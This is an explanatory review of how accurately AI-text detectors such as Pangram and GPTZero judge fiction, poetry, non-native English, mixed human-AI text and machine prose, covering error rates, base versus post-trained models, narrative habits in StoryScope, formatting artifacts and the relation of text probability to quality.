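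Epoch AI generated its machine-written texts with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using two kinds of prompt. The first was a plain request such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". Pangram caught all 99 of the resulting stories, and the other two detectors missed one each. The second gave the model five passages by a particular author and asked for something new in that author's style. Pangram missed one of the 99 fiction imitations and GPTZero missed two. Scientific imitations were much harder to detect. Pangram missed 25 of 99 and GPTZero missed 24.

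Imitation worked least well in fiction, at least when the model had only five samples. By contrast, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* reports a flag rate of only 3% for models trained on an author's complete books.

Epoch AI found no false positives in 165 passages of fiction, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.8%. When a test of *n* independent texts produces no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level. For Jabarian and Imas's thousand novel excerpts, that limit is 0.3%. Epoch AI took five passages from each author, so its texts weren't fully independent and its real limit is somewhat higher.

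*Frontier models need only one text* tested Pangram 4.1 on texts from 24 public datasets of fiction, essays, news and other writing, including the long stories in the StoryScope dataset. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram. Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human documents in English and caught 97% of the fully machine-written ones. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given a simple prompt, also caught 97% and wrongly flagged one human document. Older general-purpose models were much less accurate. GPT-4o, from 2024, got 55% of its judgements about prose right, and guessing would have got about 50%.

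Detectors may have been trained on the public datasets used to test them. To check for this, the researchers added 200 stories published by people or generated by models after the detectors' training cutoffs. Accuracy on these was at most 3.4% lower than on the other fiction, which suggests that memorisation explains little of the result.

One dataset in the same paper contains stories that people wrote in their own words from ideas supplied by a model, as a novelist might after planning a book with a chatbot. Pangram labelled 4% of the sampled texts of this kind as AI and none of the fully human ones. The sample was small, so the difference could be due to chance, but a borrowed plot might also carry over some patterns typical of the model.

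The best figures for poetry come from the company itself. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives false positive rates of 0.05% for poems, about 0.01% for short stories and 0.003% for books. The rate for poems is about a tenth of the 0.49% that Masrour and colleagues reported for version 3.3.

Those two rates probably come from different versions of the detector or different collections of poems. Pangram itself has called poetry a challenging domain, so a poetry editor would be wise to plan for the higher rate.

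### RAID and the models that came after it

RAID, which Liam Dugan and colleagues released in 2024, is the best-known public benchmark that includes poems. It covers eight genres, including poetry and books, and eleven models from the GPT-2 to GPT-4 era. Its "books" are plot summaries, so only the poems are creative writing. Dugan and colleagues found that detectors could easily be fooled by text from models that were new to them, and by changes to a model's settings, such as a penalty for repeating words.

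RAID is now mostly of historical interest, but newer detectors still make mistakes on it. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set their open detectors to a false positive rate of 1% on human texts from outside RAID before running them on RAID. Binoculars and an open version of Pangram each caught about 72% of the machine texts. The commercial Pangram 4 missed 36% of the machine texts that the open version had missed and 4% of those it had caught, which works out to about 13% of all the machine texts.

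That is far worse than the 3% that Pangram 4.1 missed in *Frontier models need only one text*. The most likely reason is that several of RAID's generators are base models, and Pangram classified most base-model prose as human in Anand and colleagues' experiment. Few people would use a base model to write a story for a magazine, so tests on current assistants are more useful to an editor.

In Epoch AI's imitation test, the hardest model family to detect depended on the detector. Pangram missed 20% of Gemini's passages and 5% each of Claude's and GPT-5.5's, while Originality.ai had the most trouble with GPT-5.5, missing 27%. Most of Pangram's misses were scientific texts. For plain requests, the company reports in a case study that Emily Bender reproduces that Pangram 4 labelled 998 of 1,000 texts by Gemini 3.8 Flash as fully AI-generated and the other two as human.

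### Very short and very long texts

Jabarian and Imas tested passages of under 50 words separately, using reviews, blog posts and news items but no fiction. Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of the product reviews and 2.5% of the restaurant reviews, and GPTZero about 3% of each. Pangram also missed 22% of Claude Opus 4's short news items, although there seem to have been only nine of them. Originality.ai returned no score for some of the passages. A short lyric poem contains no more text for a detector to analyze than these reviews did.

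Pangram can also misclassify passages just over the 50-word minimum, and may give them an extreme score. *Does Pangram Work on Substack?* (Karo, 2026) gives two examples from transcripts of people talking in meetings, one of 65 words and one of 52, both of which Pangram scored as 100% AI. Two examples can't establish an error rate, but they are a reason not to judge a writer on a single paragraph.

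The essayist Freddie deBoer (2026) ran into the same problem with a longer extract. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, he describes an essay of about 5,000 words that Pangram classified as 100% human with high confidence. When he submitted a section of about 300 words from the essay on its own, Pangram classified it as 100% AI, also with high confidence. When he cut that section into smaller pieces, they were classified as human. DeBoer says that no AI had any part in the essay. If so, only the result for the 300-word section was wrong.

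Detectors aren't always more accurate on longer texts. Pangram says the version of its detector before 3.3 sometimes labelled machine-written documents of over 2,000 words as mixed, because it classified passages near the end as human-written. Many short stories are longer than 2,000 words. The company says version 3.3 made this error much less often.

### Languages other than English

In 2024 Emi and Spero reported accuracies of 98.1% to 99.95% for Pangram in seven languages, including Spanish, Russian and Chinese. In an independent test two years later, Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 detected only 71% of the machine-written texts in a benchmark of essays, papers, news and social media posts in languages such as Chinese, German, Russian and Italian. The open version of Pangram detected 36% and Binoculars 15%.

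One reason for the gap may be that the machine texts in the independent benchmark came from 2023 models. Another is that Emi and Spero used synthetic mirrors for both training and testing, and detectors tend to do better on texts that resemble their training data.

False positives in other languages depend heavily on the detector. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), which proposes a new detection method, used English texts to set a threshold meant to flag 5% of human writing, but it flagged 11.8% of human texts in Spanish. Visokay and colleagues found a larger increase with the open version of Pangram. At a threshold meant to flag 1%, it flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of bilingual ones.

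Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 pages from the same period. These results suggest that it rarely flags human writing in any language, but that outside English it misses a lot of machine text. None of these tests used fiction, however. Translated fiction may need particular care, since Pangram noticed slightly more false positives in version 3.3 when human-written text had been through Google Translate.

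### Writers who use English as a second or regional language

The best-known evidence of unfairness in detectors comes from a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which Schnell (2026) recounts in *Who Wrote This?*. The researchers gave seven detectors 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, a test of English. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. Of the 91 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. When the researchers used a chatbot to improve the essays' wording, the average fell to 11.6%, even though the essays had now been edited by AI.

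Low perplexity probably explains much of this, since a writer with a smaller English vocabulary tends to choose commoner and more predictable words.

Newer detectors do much better on the same essays. Emi and Spero kept all 91 essays out of Pangram's training data and reported that it produced no false positives on them. They reported a false positive rate of 7.7%, or about seven essays, for GPTZero after an update in October 2023. They also found no false positives in 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English. In 5,600 essays by undergraduates at Asian universities, the rate was 0.09%, or about five essays.

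These figures all come from one company, which has an interest in them. More recently, Pangram reported no false positives in 25,996 American school essays, including some by English learners. Emily Bender finds this suspicious because perfect results often mean that a test is flawed, for example because the test texts were also in the training data. Her worry has some basis, since Emi and Spero had already used the same collection of essays for their 2024 benchmark. Visokay and colleagues, who had no stake in the result, also found almost no false positives, but they tested web pages rather than learners' essays.

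Detector bias has become a more pressing question for African writers since the allegations over the Caine Prize. Timi Olagunju argued in the *Pan African Review* that detectors are biased against African authors, who learn to write careful, grammatically correct English. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, responds with a test by the blogger Cremieux, in which Pangram flagged none of 150 articles that the same magazine had published before 2024. The share of flagged articles rose in 2024 and climbed steeply in 2025 and 2026. If a regional style triggered the detector, it should have flagged the older articles too.

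This is a good argument, but it has limits. Cremieux considers the possibility that Pangram was trained on the older articles as examples of human writing. No flags in 150 articles is also compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 2%, and results for magazine articles may not carry over to short stories. The 2023 finding doesn't seem to apply to the current version of Pangram, and 61% is probably far too high for GPTZero as well. The finding may still hold for free detectors that rely on perplexity.

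### Mixed text

Detectors are harder to test on mixed text because people disagree about which label is correct. *Frontier models need only one text* counts any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, even if the model changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only when the editing exceeds a threshold. The paper leaves Pangram's results on this kind of text out of its scores because Pangram would have been marked wrong for following its own definition.

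Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, says the detector most needs to improve on mixed human-AI text. According to EconoTimes' *Pangram CEO Says AI Detector Struggles With Mixed Human-AI Text*, Spero said in December 2026 that writing done without AI should score 100% human, but that a passage written entirely by AI may not score 100% AI. The hardest cases are drafts that a model wrote and a person then revised. Spero was responding to the programmer Eric S. Raymond, who rejected Pangram's finding that parts of his post might be AI-generated. Raymond had talked to a chatbot for research before writing the post. Spero conceded that the post's bullet points may have raised its AI score.

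There is better data on the opposite case, in which a model edits a person's draft. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Gemini 3 Flash improved the prose of each abstract and, separately, wrote a new one from the full article. The table gives the share of abstracts that each detector flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

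| Version of the abstract | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Lightly edited by the model | 64.4% | 37.6% | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Newly written by the model | 97.4% | 84.3% | 97.3% | 85.1% |

Karr and colleagues conclude that detectors punish honest authors who use AI only to polish their work. But "light" understates the edits they describe, because the model was prompted to rewrite the abstract, improve the prose and make it sound more human, not just to correct grammar. The detectors were therefore picking up real AI rewriting. A flag becomes unjust when an institution treats it as proof that the author didn't do the work. Changing the threshold doesn't help much. For the recent abstracts, Pangram flagged between 80% and 85% of the light edits at every threshold from 0.4 to 0.6.

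The share of recent originals flagged varied widely by field. Pangram flagged 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. Karr and colleagues link this to the longer, more academic words used in the humanities. But neither detector flagged any originals from 2013–15, 74 of which were in theology. Theologians presumably used long words then too, so the more likely explanation is that many recent authors had help from AI.

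Different types of detector also perform differently on co-written texts. Visokay and colleagues used 258 essays and scientific texts that people had co-written with current models, which had typically produced about three-quarters of the words. The open version of Pangram flagged 94% of them, while Binoculars flagged 34%. Binoculars had done just as well as the open Pangram on fully machine-written English, so a good result on such text doesn't guarantee a good result on mixed text.

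*Frankentext* (2025) tested detection on stories that models built largely out of fragments of human writing. In one setting, Pangram labelled 59% of the stories human. People had written most of the words, but a model had chosen and joined the fragments, so "human" was not obviously the wrong label. Pangram detected more AI in the later parts of the stories, where the models copied less and wrote more themselves.

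A publisher also has to decide how to treat a verdict of "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays from before ChatGPT. Both had very low false positive rates when only "AI" verdicts counted as flags. Pangram's rate was much higher when "mixed" verdicts counted too, and GPTZero's rose about tenfold when low-confidence verdicts also counted. A magazine that rejects every "mixed" story therefore can't rely on the error rates that companies advertise for "AI" verdicts.

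### How many of the flagged writers are human

The false positive rate is the share of human texts that a detector wrongly flags. The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many entries are machine-written, as in the earlier magazine example. *Scanning for Pangram errors*, by the organiser of an online community for romance readers, misreads Pangram's rate of 1 in 10,000 as the chance that a flagged text is human.

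Suppose that a competition receives 9,500 stories written by people and 500 written by machines, so that 5% of the 10,000 entries are machine-written, and that the detector catches all 500. The human share of the flagged stories is then the number of human stories flagged, divided by that number plus 500.

| False positive rate | Human stories flagged | Machine stories flagged | Share of flagged stories that are human |
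|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 3.8 | 500 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 9% | 855 | 500 | 63% |

Each of the three rates is realistic for some detector. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* cites 0.04% for Pangram 3.3. Researchers often set open detectors to 1%, as Visokay and colleagues did. Emi and Spero measured 9.24% for a competitor, Originality.ai, in 2024, and Epoch AI independently measured about 10% for the same company on fiction. At that rate, most of the writers the competition accused would be innocent.

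If the detector missed 50 of the 500 machine stories, these shares would rise only slightly, to 0.8%, 17% and 66%. The proportion of machine-written entries matters much more. If it were 1% instead of 5%, the human shares would be about 4%, 50% and 90%.

If a poetry competition had the same numbers, about 9% of the flagged entries would be written by humans at the higher of Pangram's two rates for poems.

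The independent evidence on fiction is also too thin to confirm a false-positive rate as low as 0.04%. Epoch AI found no errors in 165 passages, which is compatible with a true rate of 1.8%. At that rate, about a quarter of the competition's flagged stories would be human. The thousand novel excerpts reduce that possible share to about 5%, if the error rate is the same for new short stories as for old novels.

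## What the score responds to in machine-written prose

Prose from a language model that was never trained as a chat assistant is a better test of whether a high score reflects a story's origin or its style. Ordinary chatbot output can't separate the two, because it is machine-written and also has the style that developers train into chat assistants.

### Base models and assistants continue the same stories

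Anand and colleagues ran this test with 500 human-written texts, 100 each of short stories, news articles, opinion pieces, student essays and scientific abstracts. The stories were written several years before ChatGPT and came from a Reddit forum where people write fiction from prompts. The researchers took the opening of each text, about 75 words for a story, and used the author's own continuation alongside continuations by base and post-trained models. They discarded any machine continuation that was more than 20% longer or shorter than the author's. The models were all fairly small and came from open families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

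Pangram flagged 98.5% of the text from post-trained models and 9.2% of the text from base models. GPTZero showed a similar gap, flagging 84.5% and 2.9%. Both detectors mostly responded to what post-training adds, probably because companies train them largely on text from chat assistants, since that is what their customers want to catch.

The gap was widest for the detectors that were best at telling human writing from assistant writing. On the short stories, Pangram was 100% accurate at this, GPTZero 87%, Binoculars 85% and Originality.ai 72%. Originality.ai's errors included labelling human texts as AI, which it also did in Epoch AI's test of published fiction. Only Fast-DetectGPT did not flag the post-trained models more often than the base models, and it was unreliable on human writing too.

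Part of the gap comes from the prompts. Base models received the line "The following is a short story" and then the opening, while post-trained models were told to write a story on the original Reddit prompt, beginning with a given phrase. When Anand and colleagues gave three post-trained models the same plain prompt as their base models, the gap shrank but remained large. The post-trained versions' flag rates were still higher by 51 percentage points for Llama, 31 for Qwen and 90 for Gemma.

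The 9.2% of base-model texts that Pangram flagged may contain traces of machine generation that don't depend on post-training. Alternatively, some base models may have picked up the assistant style from chatbot prose, which now appears on many of the web pages they learn from. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

A second measurement, which needed no detector, also found a difference between the two kinds of model. Anand and colleagues searched for each continuation's phrases in a collection of about 3.5 terabytes of text, nearly all from before 2023. For each word $i$ in a text of $N$ words, they found $\ell_i$, the length of the longest run of words that starts there and appears verbatim in the collection. They then took the average:

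$$\rho=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i$$

If a collection contains only "the cat sat on the mat" and the word "gin", the matching runs starting at each word of "the cat sat on gin" are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 words long. Their average is 2.2. In the fiction test, the average was 10.3 for the human authors, 6.8 for the base models and 5.2 for the post-trained models. Runs of ten words or more covered 68%, 26% and 12% of the words, respectively.

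The human figures are probably too high because the collection includes Reddit comments, where the stories first appeared. The comparison between base and post-trained models is fairer, although a base model may also have reproduced passages from its training data. In all five genres, post-training moved the prose further from phrases people had already written. That doesn't make the prose more original in the sense readers would mean, since a model can keep repeating its own patterns without copying anyone.

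An editor who chose the continuation with the lowest AI-likelihood score would usually have picked the worse one, because the base models scored low but wrote less well than the post-trained models. Anand and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare continuations of 50 openings and rate them from 1 to 5. The post-trained models averaged 1.7 points more than the base models for fluency and 2.8 more for relevance, meaning how well the text kept to the task. Part of the relevance gap arose because the base models were given the opening but not the Reddit prompt. A language model may also favour prose like its own. But one of the researchers, rating the texts without knowing which model had written them, also preferred the post-trained ones, by 0.9 points for fluency and 1.0 for relevance.

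### Suppressing the assistant style inside a model

Anand and colleagues also changed the style while keeping the writer the same. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. For each post-trained model, the researchers identified one direction in those numbers that distinguished it from its base model, and suppressed that direction while the model wrote.

Suppressing the chosen direction lowered Pangram's flag rate on 500 new openings by 73 to 98 percentage points in seven of the eleven models. For Gemma, the rate fell from 100% to 2%. In the four models where the researchers also tried suppressing random directions, doing so lowered Pangram's flag rate by at most 1.6 points. The researchers had used Pangram to choose the direction, so its results may overstate the method's effect. They did not use GPTZero to make that choice, and its flag rate still fell by 44 to 72 points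 in the same four models.

Suppression made the writing somewhat worse. Claude rated the altered texts about three-quarters of a point lower than the originals for both fluency and relevance, though still above the base models. The human rater found a gap of half a point for fluency and none for relevance. Many of the altered texts were plainer and more direct, with fewer headings and rhetorical flourishes, but in others the prose broke down. One essay on Chinese culture, formal and coherent in the original, contained phrases like "we can't be the same like them" after the change. Stronger suppression lowered the AI-likelihood scores further but did more damage, so some of those lower scores came from broken prose.

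The method barely worked on some models. Pangram's flag rate fell by only about 6 points for OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 and by 10 for the smallest Qwen model, so the assistant style probably isn't a single removable component in every model. The method was also sometimes less effective on fiction. In a smaller test with 25 openings per genre, Pangram still flagged 56% of the altered Llama stories, compared with 8% of the Llama news articles and 20% of the stories from a Qwen model of similar size.

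This is strong evidence that the score responds to style, because the author was a machine both before and after the change. The experiment doesn't show which part of post-training creates the style. Developers train assistants on example answers and on people's preferences between answers, and they add safety rules and formatting conventions. Any of these could contribute.

### Plot and theme in 61,608 stories

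Apart from wording, machines also tend to make different choices from people about plot and theme, as Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues found in *StoryScope* (2026). They collected 10,272 published short stories by people, had a model infer a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The models refused 24 requests, which left 61,608 stories, including the human ones, averaging about 4,750 words.

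To describe the stories without using their wording, the researchers had GPT-5.1 summarise 600 of them under headings such as plot, time and setting, and compare the versions that different authors had written from the same prompt. From these comparisons, it proposed questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the main character's choices or outside events resolve the plot. Merging duplicates left 304 questions, which Gemini 3 Flash answered for every story. Two people checked a sample of 240 answers and mostly agreed with the model.

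Of the 304 questions, 257 concerned narrative and 47 depended on style. Russell and colleagues trained classifiers on the answers and tested them on stories from 1,377 new prompts. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the labels "human" and "AI". Each F1 score combines the share of texts given the label that belong to it with the share of texts belonging to it that the classifier finds. Macro-F1 suits this test because five stories in six are machine-written, so a program that labelled every story AI would be right 83% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 45%.

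| What the classifier used | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| 257 answers about narrative | 93.2% |
| 39 answers about style | 85.8% |
| All 304 answers | 96.0% |
| The story's text, with a neural network trained on these stories | 99.9% |
| 144 counts of things like sentence length and punctuation | 99.8% |
| Binoculars, with no training on these stories | 55.9% |
| The number of words in the story | 55.9% |

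The wording is enough to identify ordinary, unedited output from these five models. Classifiers that worked from the text itself were almost perfect, even though the neural network used at most the first 512 tokens, which is the first page or two of a story and too little to contain most plots. The table doesn't show that plot is a more reliable sign of machine writing than style, because the narrative classifier had over six times as many answers to work with as the style classifier, and the style answers were one model's impressions of the prose.

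Binoculars did no better than a classifier that used only story length. It had done well on the capybara passage and classified Anand and colleagues' much shorter stories with 85% accuracy, so its results on short fiction are a poor guide to its accuracy on long stories by newer models.

The narrative differences are still interesting, because a score based on wording doesn't measure them directly. The table gives some of the largest.

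| What happens in the story | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion appears mainly through the body | 81% | 38% |
| Smell is a prominent sense | 82% | 57% |
| The narrator comments on the theme | 77% | 52% |
| Characters use dialogue for philosophical debate | 59% | 34% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The main character's choices resolve the plot | 69% | 46% |
| The ending turns on inner understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
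| The main character's choices are morally ambiguous | 38% | 59% |
| The story names a specific book, author or other work | 24% | 47% |

Human authors also jumped around in time more often and used more surprises that changed the meaning of earlier scenes. These differences were smaller, at about 0.3 points on five-point scales.

In a hypothetical story, a woman clears out her dead father's house. Her chest tightens at the smell of his tobacco, she decides to forgive him, and the narrator reflects on how hard it is to forgive. The story has most of the habits in the table, but plenty of people have written stories like it, some of them very good. More than half of the human stories in the study had a narrator who commented on the theme, and more than half had no subplots. The classifier reached 93.2% by combining many weak signs, and no single habit would justify accusing an author of using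 AI.

Some of the differences may come from how the study generated its stories. A prompt inferred from a finished story includes the premise and some indication of the theme, but it leaves out most of the digressions. A model that follows it closely will tend to produce a single plot with an obvious theme. The human authors had no such prompt, and editors had already chosen their stories for publication. A person writing from the same summary might also produce a tidier story than the original.

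Russell and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The human stories were longer on average, but the narrative classifier's result stayed at 93.2% when they compared stories of similar length. It also changed very little when they removed prompts for which a model may have recalled the original story. Most of those originals were famous, such as *The Yellow Wallpaper*. Results varied by topic, from 90.0% for mysteries to 96.2% for historical fiction.

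The five models also had their own habits. Claude's plots escalated less than the others', GPT's stories used gossip to drive the plot more often, and 88% of Gemini's had bleak, oppressive settings. A classifier using only the narrative answers identified the correct source (one of the five models or a human) 68% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. When it was wrong, it usually confused one model with another.

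In this set of 304 answers, the human stories were also more unusual. The researchers measured how much each story differed from the 25 most similar ones, and the human version was the most unusual of the six for 58% of prompts. This measure is closer to originality than a detector score is, but it doesn't measure quality, since a muddled story can also be unusual. The most unusual 1% of the test stories included 42 by people and 41 by models, so an editor couldn't identify a human author by how unusual a story is either.

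A line edit removes few of these habits. Russell and colleagues had Gemini rewrite 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, overwrought description and other marks of AI prose, and the narrative classifier's macro-F1 fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. In the accuracy tests, Pangram labelled as AI just 4% of the texts that people wrote in their own words from a model's ideas. These results suggest that wording and plot can vary independently. A low score from a detector that processes a page or two at a time is therefore weak evidence that a person devised the plot, and a high score doesn't show that the plot is formulaic.

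### Accidents of the training data

Detectors can also learn differences that have nothing to do with how anyone writes. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) found that in three sets of scientific abstracts used to train and test detectors, many of the human texts still had the line breaks of their source files. In two of these sets, the typical human line was 76 characters long, while most machine abstracts had much longer lines because they came straight from a model. Every human abstract in those two sets contained a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine ones. On one set, a rule that only looked for a double space was 99% accurate.

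Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested whether existing detectors used such cues by giving machine-written abstracts the line breaks and spacing of human ones, without changing a word. As a control, they gave the same abstracts a typical machine layout. They ran three open detectors on both versions. In the most sensitive detector, which was built to catch ChatGPT, the human layout reversed between 42% and 58% of the correct verdicts, over and above the control. That detector had caught fewer than half of the machine abstracts before the change. Across all the machine abstracts, the human layout lowered its average score by 0.20 to 0.27.

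Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the effect reversed in one collection where the machine texts had the line breaks. There, the machine layout made the same detector more likely to classify a text as human. The average score from RADAR, another of the three detectors, hardly changed on the abstracts. RADAR's developers had trained it against a program that paraphrases text to avoid detection, which may have made it less dependent on layout.

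Voznyuk and Grabovoy also trained a classifier on the abstracts with their original formatting. Its macro-F1 was above 99% on abstracts of the same kind but 33% on four collections without the formatting difference. A classifier gets 33% on a balanced test by giving every text the same label. When they standardised the formatting before training, macro-F1 on the four collections rose to 65%.

Preparing a text for analysis can have a similar effect. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) studied 1,882 Russian documents, 1,079 written by four models and the rest by people before 2022. A classifier given only the source of each document separated human from machine texts perfectly in the median test (an AUROC of 1), because no website or model had supplied both kinds. A classifier given 22 stylistic features reached 0.997, but it could have learned how particular websites present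 text as well as how machines write.

The detector learned partly from extraction errors, which had left repeated sentences in a few of the human documents and none of the machine ones. When Kirichenko lengthened 60 test documents by repeating sentences, which also merged many paragraphs, 109 of 464 verdicts changed, all to "human".

Bold type also affected the score. Kirichenko's software used it to tell headings from ordinary prose. Removing the bold markers from one machine-written article left all 14,485 characters of the cleaned text unchanged, but the software then counted some headings as prose. The estimated probability that a machine had written the article fell from at least 0.97 to at most 0.23 in all six versions of the classifier that applied to it.

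Kirichenko also asked the models to write on the same topics with and without an instruction to avoid typical AI features. The texts written with the instruction scored as less machine-like on three measures, including the classifier and a likelihood score. But a language model acting as a judge rated them as slightly more machine-like, by half a point on a 100-point scale. This was one researcher's work on one corpus, with a classifier built for the purpose.

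Features of the writing itself can also be unreliable signs of AI authorship when the kind of text changes. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) used measures such as sentence length and vocabulary to train classifiers on two public datasets, PAN CLEF and COLING. PAN CLEF contains essays, news and fiction, while COLING is mostly informational writing, including peer reviews and scientific papers. The best classifier trained on PAN CLEF had an F1 of 97% on that dataset but 77% on COLING.

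The most influential feature for the PAN CLEF dataset was the variety of parts of speech. For COLING, it was the number of paragraphs, followed by how far a file-compression program could shrink the text. Machine texts had a higher share of distinct words than human texts in PAN CLEF (0.59 against 0.56) but a lower share in COLING (0.61 against 0.63), so an editor can't rely on a varied vocabulary as a sign of human writing.

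The COLING classifier largely treated having a single paragraph as a sign of AI writing. It caught nearly all the machine texts in the test, but it also flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts, a false positive rate of 74%. At least half of the wrongly flagged texts had one paragraph, while the human texts it classified correctly had a median of 17. Its F1 was still about 80%, because F1 for the "AI" label doesn't count human texts that were correctly identified.

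The two sets of training data also led to different results on newer models. The best classifier trained on PAN CLEF data missed 23% of texts by GPT-5.2 and under 1% of those by Gemini 3 Pro. The best one trained on COLING data missed 3% of the GPT-5.2 texts and 18% of the Gemini 3 Pro texts. At least for classifiers like these, which model is harder to detect depends on the earlier texts the classifier learned from.

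None of these three studies tested a current commercial detector, so they don't show that Pangram or GPTZero relies on line breaks or paragraph counts. Similar errors are possible with fiction, though. The human stories in *StoryScope* came from published books and the machine stories came directly from models, so stray marks from converting the books to plain text could account for some of the 99.9% result. Anand and colleagues' comparison is less vulnerable because the same software produced the base and post-trained continuations. Formatting could still have contributed to the gap between them, but only where an assistant added headings or bullet points, which are part of the style that post-training creates.

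## Text probability and human ratings of fluency and quality

The oldest detectors measure only how predictable a text is to a language model, and trained classifiers probably pick up some of the same signal. Readers dislike both very predictable and very surprising text. Between those extremes, predictability is only weakly related to quality, and the direction of the relation varies across studies. The evidence therefore doesn't support treating a low AI-likelihood score from a predictability-based detector, which indicates surprising text, as a sign of either good or bad writing.

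### The likelihood trap

A decoding method uses a language model's next-token probabilities to choose each token. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) tested whether more probable text is better, using GPT-2, an early model. GPT-2 received the first 20 words of news articles and wrote the next 30 tokens. 146 crowdworkers rated 100 of these continuations on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

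The ratings rose with log-likelihood up to a total of about −58, or −1.9 per token, and then fell. Zhang and colleagues called this the likelihood trap. In one of their examples, GPT-2 continued a complaint about a company's phone menu. The continuation with a log-likelihood of −229 contained broken names and stray symbols, the one at −86 was a readable sentence about telephone numbers, and the one at −23 mostly repeated the complaint.

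The exact turning point isn't very reliable. The curve has only 20 points, each an average for five continuations, and raters in a follow-up agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. Text beyond the turning point is rare in ordinary use, making up less than 0.5% of GPT-2's random samples. It becomes common with decoding methods that search for high-probability text, such as beam search, which develops several versions of a text at once and returns the most probable one it finds. Researchers are still designing ways to avoid the problem, as in *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (2026).

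Five invented passages show what this inverted U does to a correlation.

| Mean log-likelihood per token | Perplexity | The passage | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.6 | One sentence, over and over | 1 |
| −1.2 | 3.3 | Smooth, with many stock phrases | 3 |
| −1.9 | 6.7 | Clear, with some surprises | 4 |
| −2.6 | 13.5 | Vivid but sometimes hard to follow | 3 |
| −3.3 | 27.1 | Word salad | 1 |

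Across all five passages, the correlation between log-likelihood and rating is exactly 0, even though the rating depends only on log-likelihood. A researcher with only the first three passages would find a correlation of −0.98 and conclude that readers like surprise, while one with only the last three would find +0.98 and conclude the opposite. Two studies that use different passages can therefore find opposite correlations without either having made a mistake.

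Passages with the same probability can still differ in quality. When Zhang and colleagues paired continuations with equal total likelihoods, crowdworkers clearly preferred those from a decoding method that favours likelier tokens at each step over those from plain random sampling. Zhang and colleagues also built a decoding method that favoured probable continuations but rejected any beyond the turning point. It did worse than every other method they tried, so excluding the most probable text wasn't enough to make high probability a good guide to quality.

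### The expected information hypothesis

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, offered an explanation for the inverted U. In information theory, the information in a text is its negative log-probability, so surprising texts carry more of it. The average over all the texts a model might produce is the model's entropy, $H$. The expected information hypothesis is that text strikes people as human-like when its information is close to this average:

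$$H-\varepsilon\;\le\;-\log p(x)\;\le\;H+\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is some small margin. Text with much less information is dull, and text with much more is hard to process.

The most probable text is untypical. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains this with a biased coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The most likely single result of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but its probability is only about 1 in 38,000. Most runs of 100 tosses contain roughly ten tails. A story that takes the most likely word at every step is untypical in the same way, because human writers normally choose an unlikely word every so often.

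Meister and colleagues tested the hypothesis on stories by a version of GPT-2 trained further on Reddit fiction. Five people rated each story for fluency and naturalness. The researchers estimated the entropy for each writing prompt from 100 samples. Stories within one standard deviation of it got higher ratings than stories outside that range. The worst-rated stories tended to be too predictable rather than too surprising. This may partly reflect the choice of decoding methods, because about half of them are designed to produce high-probability text.

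Meister and colleagues treat human-likeness as necessary but not sufficient for quality. Many forgettable stories presumably contain a normal amount of information.

### Predictability after post-training

The models in these early experiments were not chat assistants. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) showed that in post-trained models, the relation between probability and quality can reverse depending on whether someone compares single texts or whole collections.

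One common kind of post-training uses a reward model, a program that scores texts according to what people are likely to prefer. Training raises the probability of high-scoring texts without letting the model move too far from its base version. In the ideal case, the new log-probability of a text $y$ is

$$\log q(y)=\log p(y)+\frac{r(y)}{\beta}+\text{constant}$$

where $p$ is the base model's probability, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ controls how strongly the reward counts. In a large collection of texts drawn from the post-trained model, the average of the left-hand side settles near a fixed value. The two averages on the right must then trade off. If $\beta$ is 1 and one collection's average base log-probability is 3 lower than another's, its average reward has to be about 3 higher.

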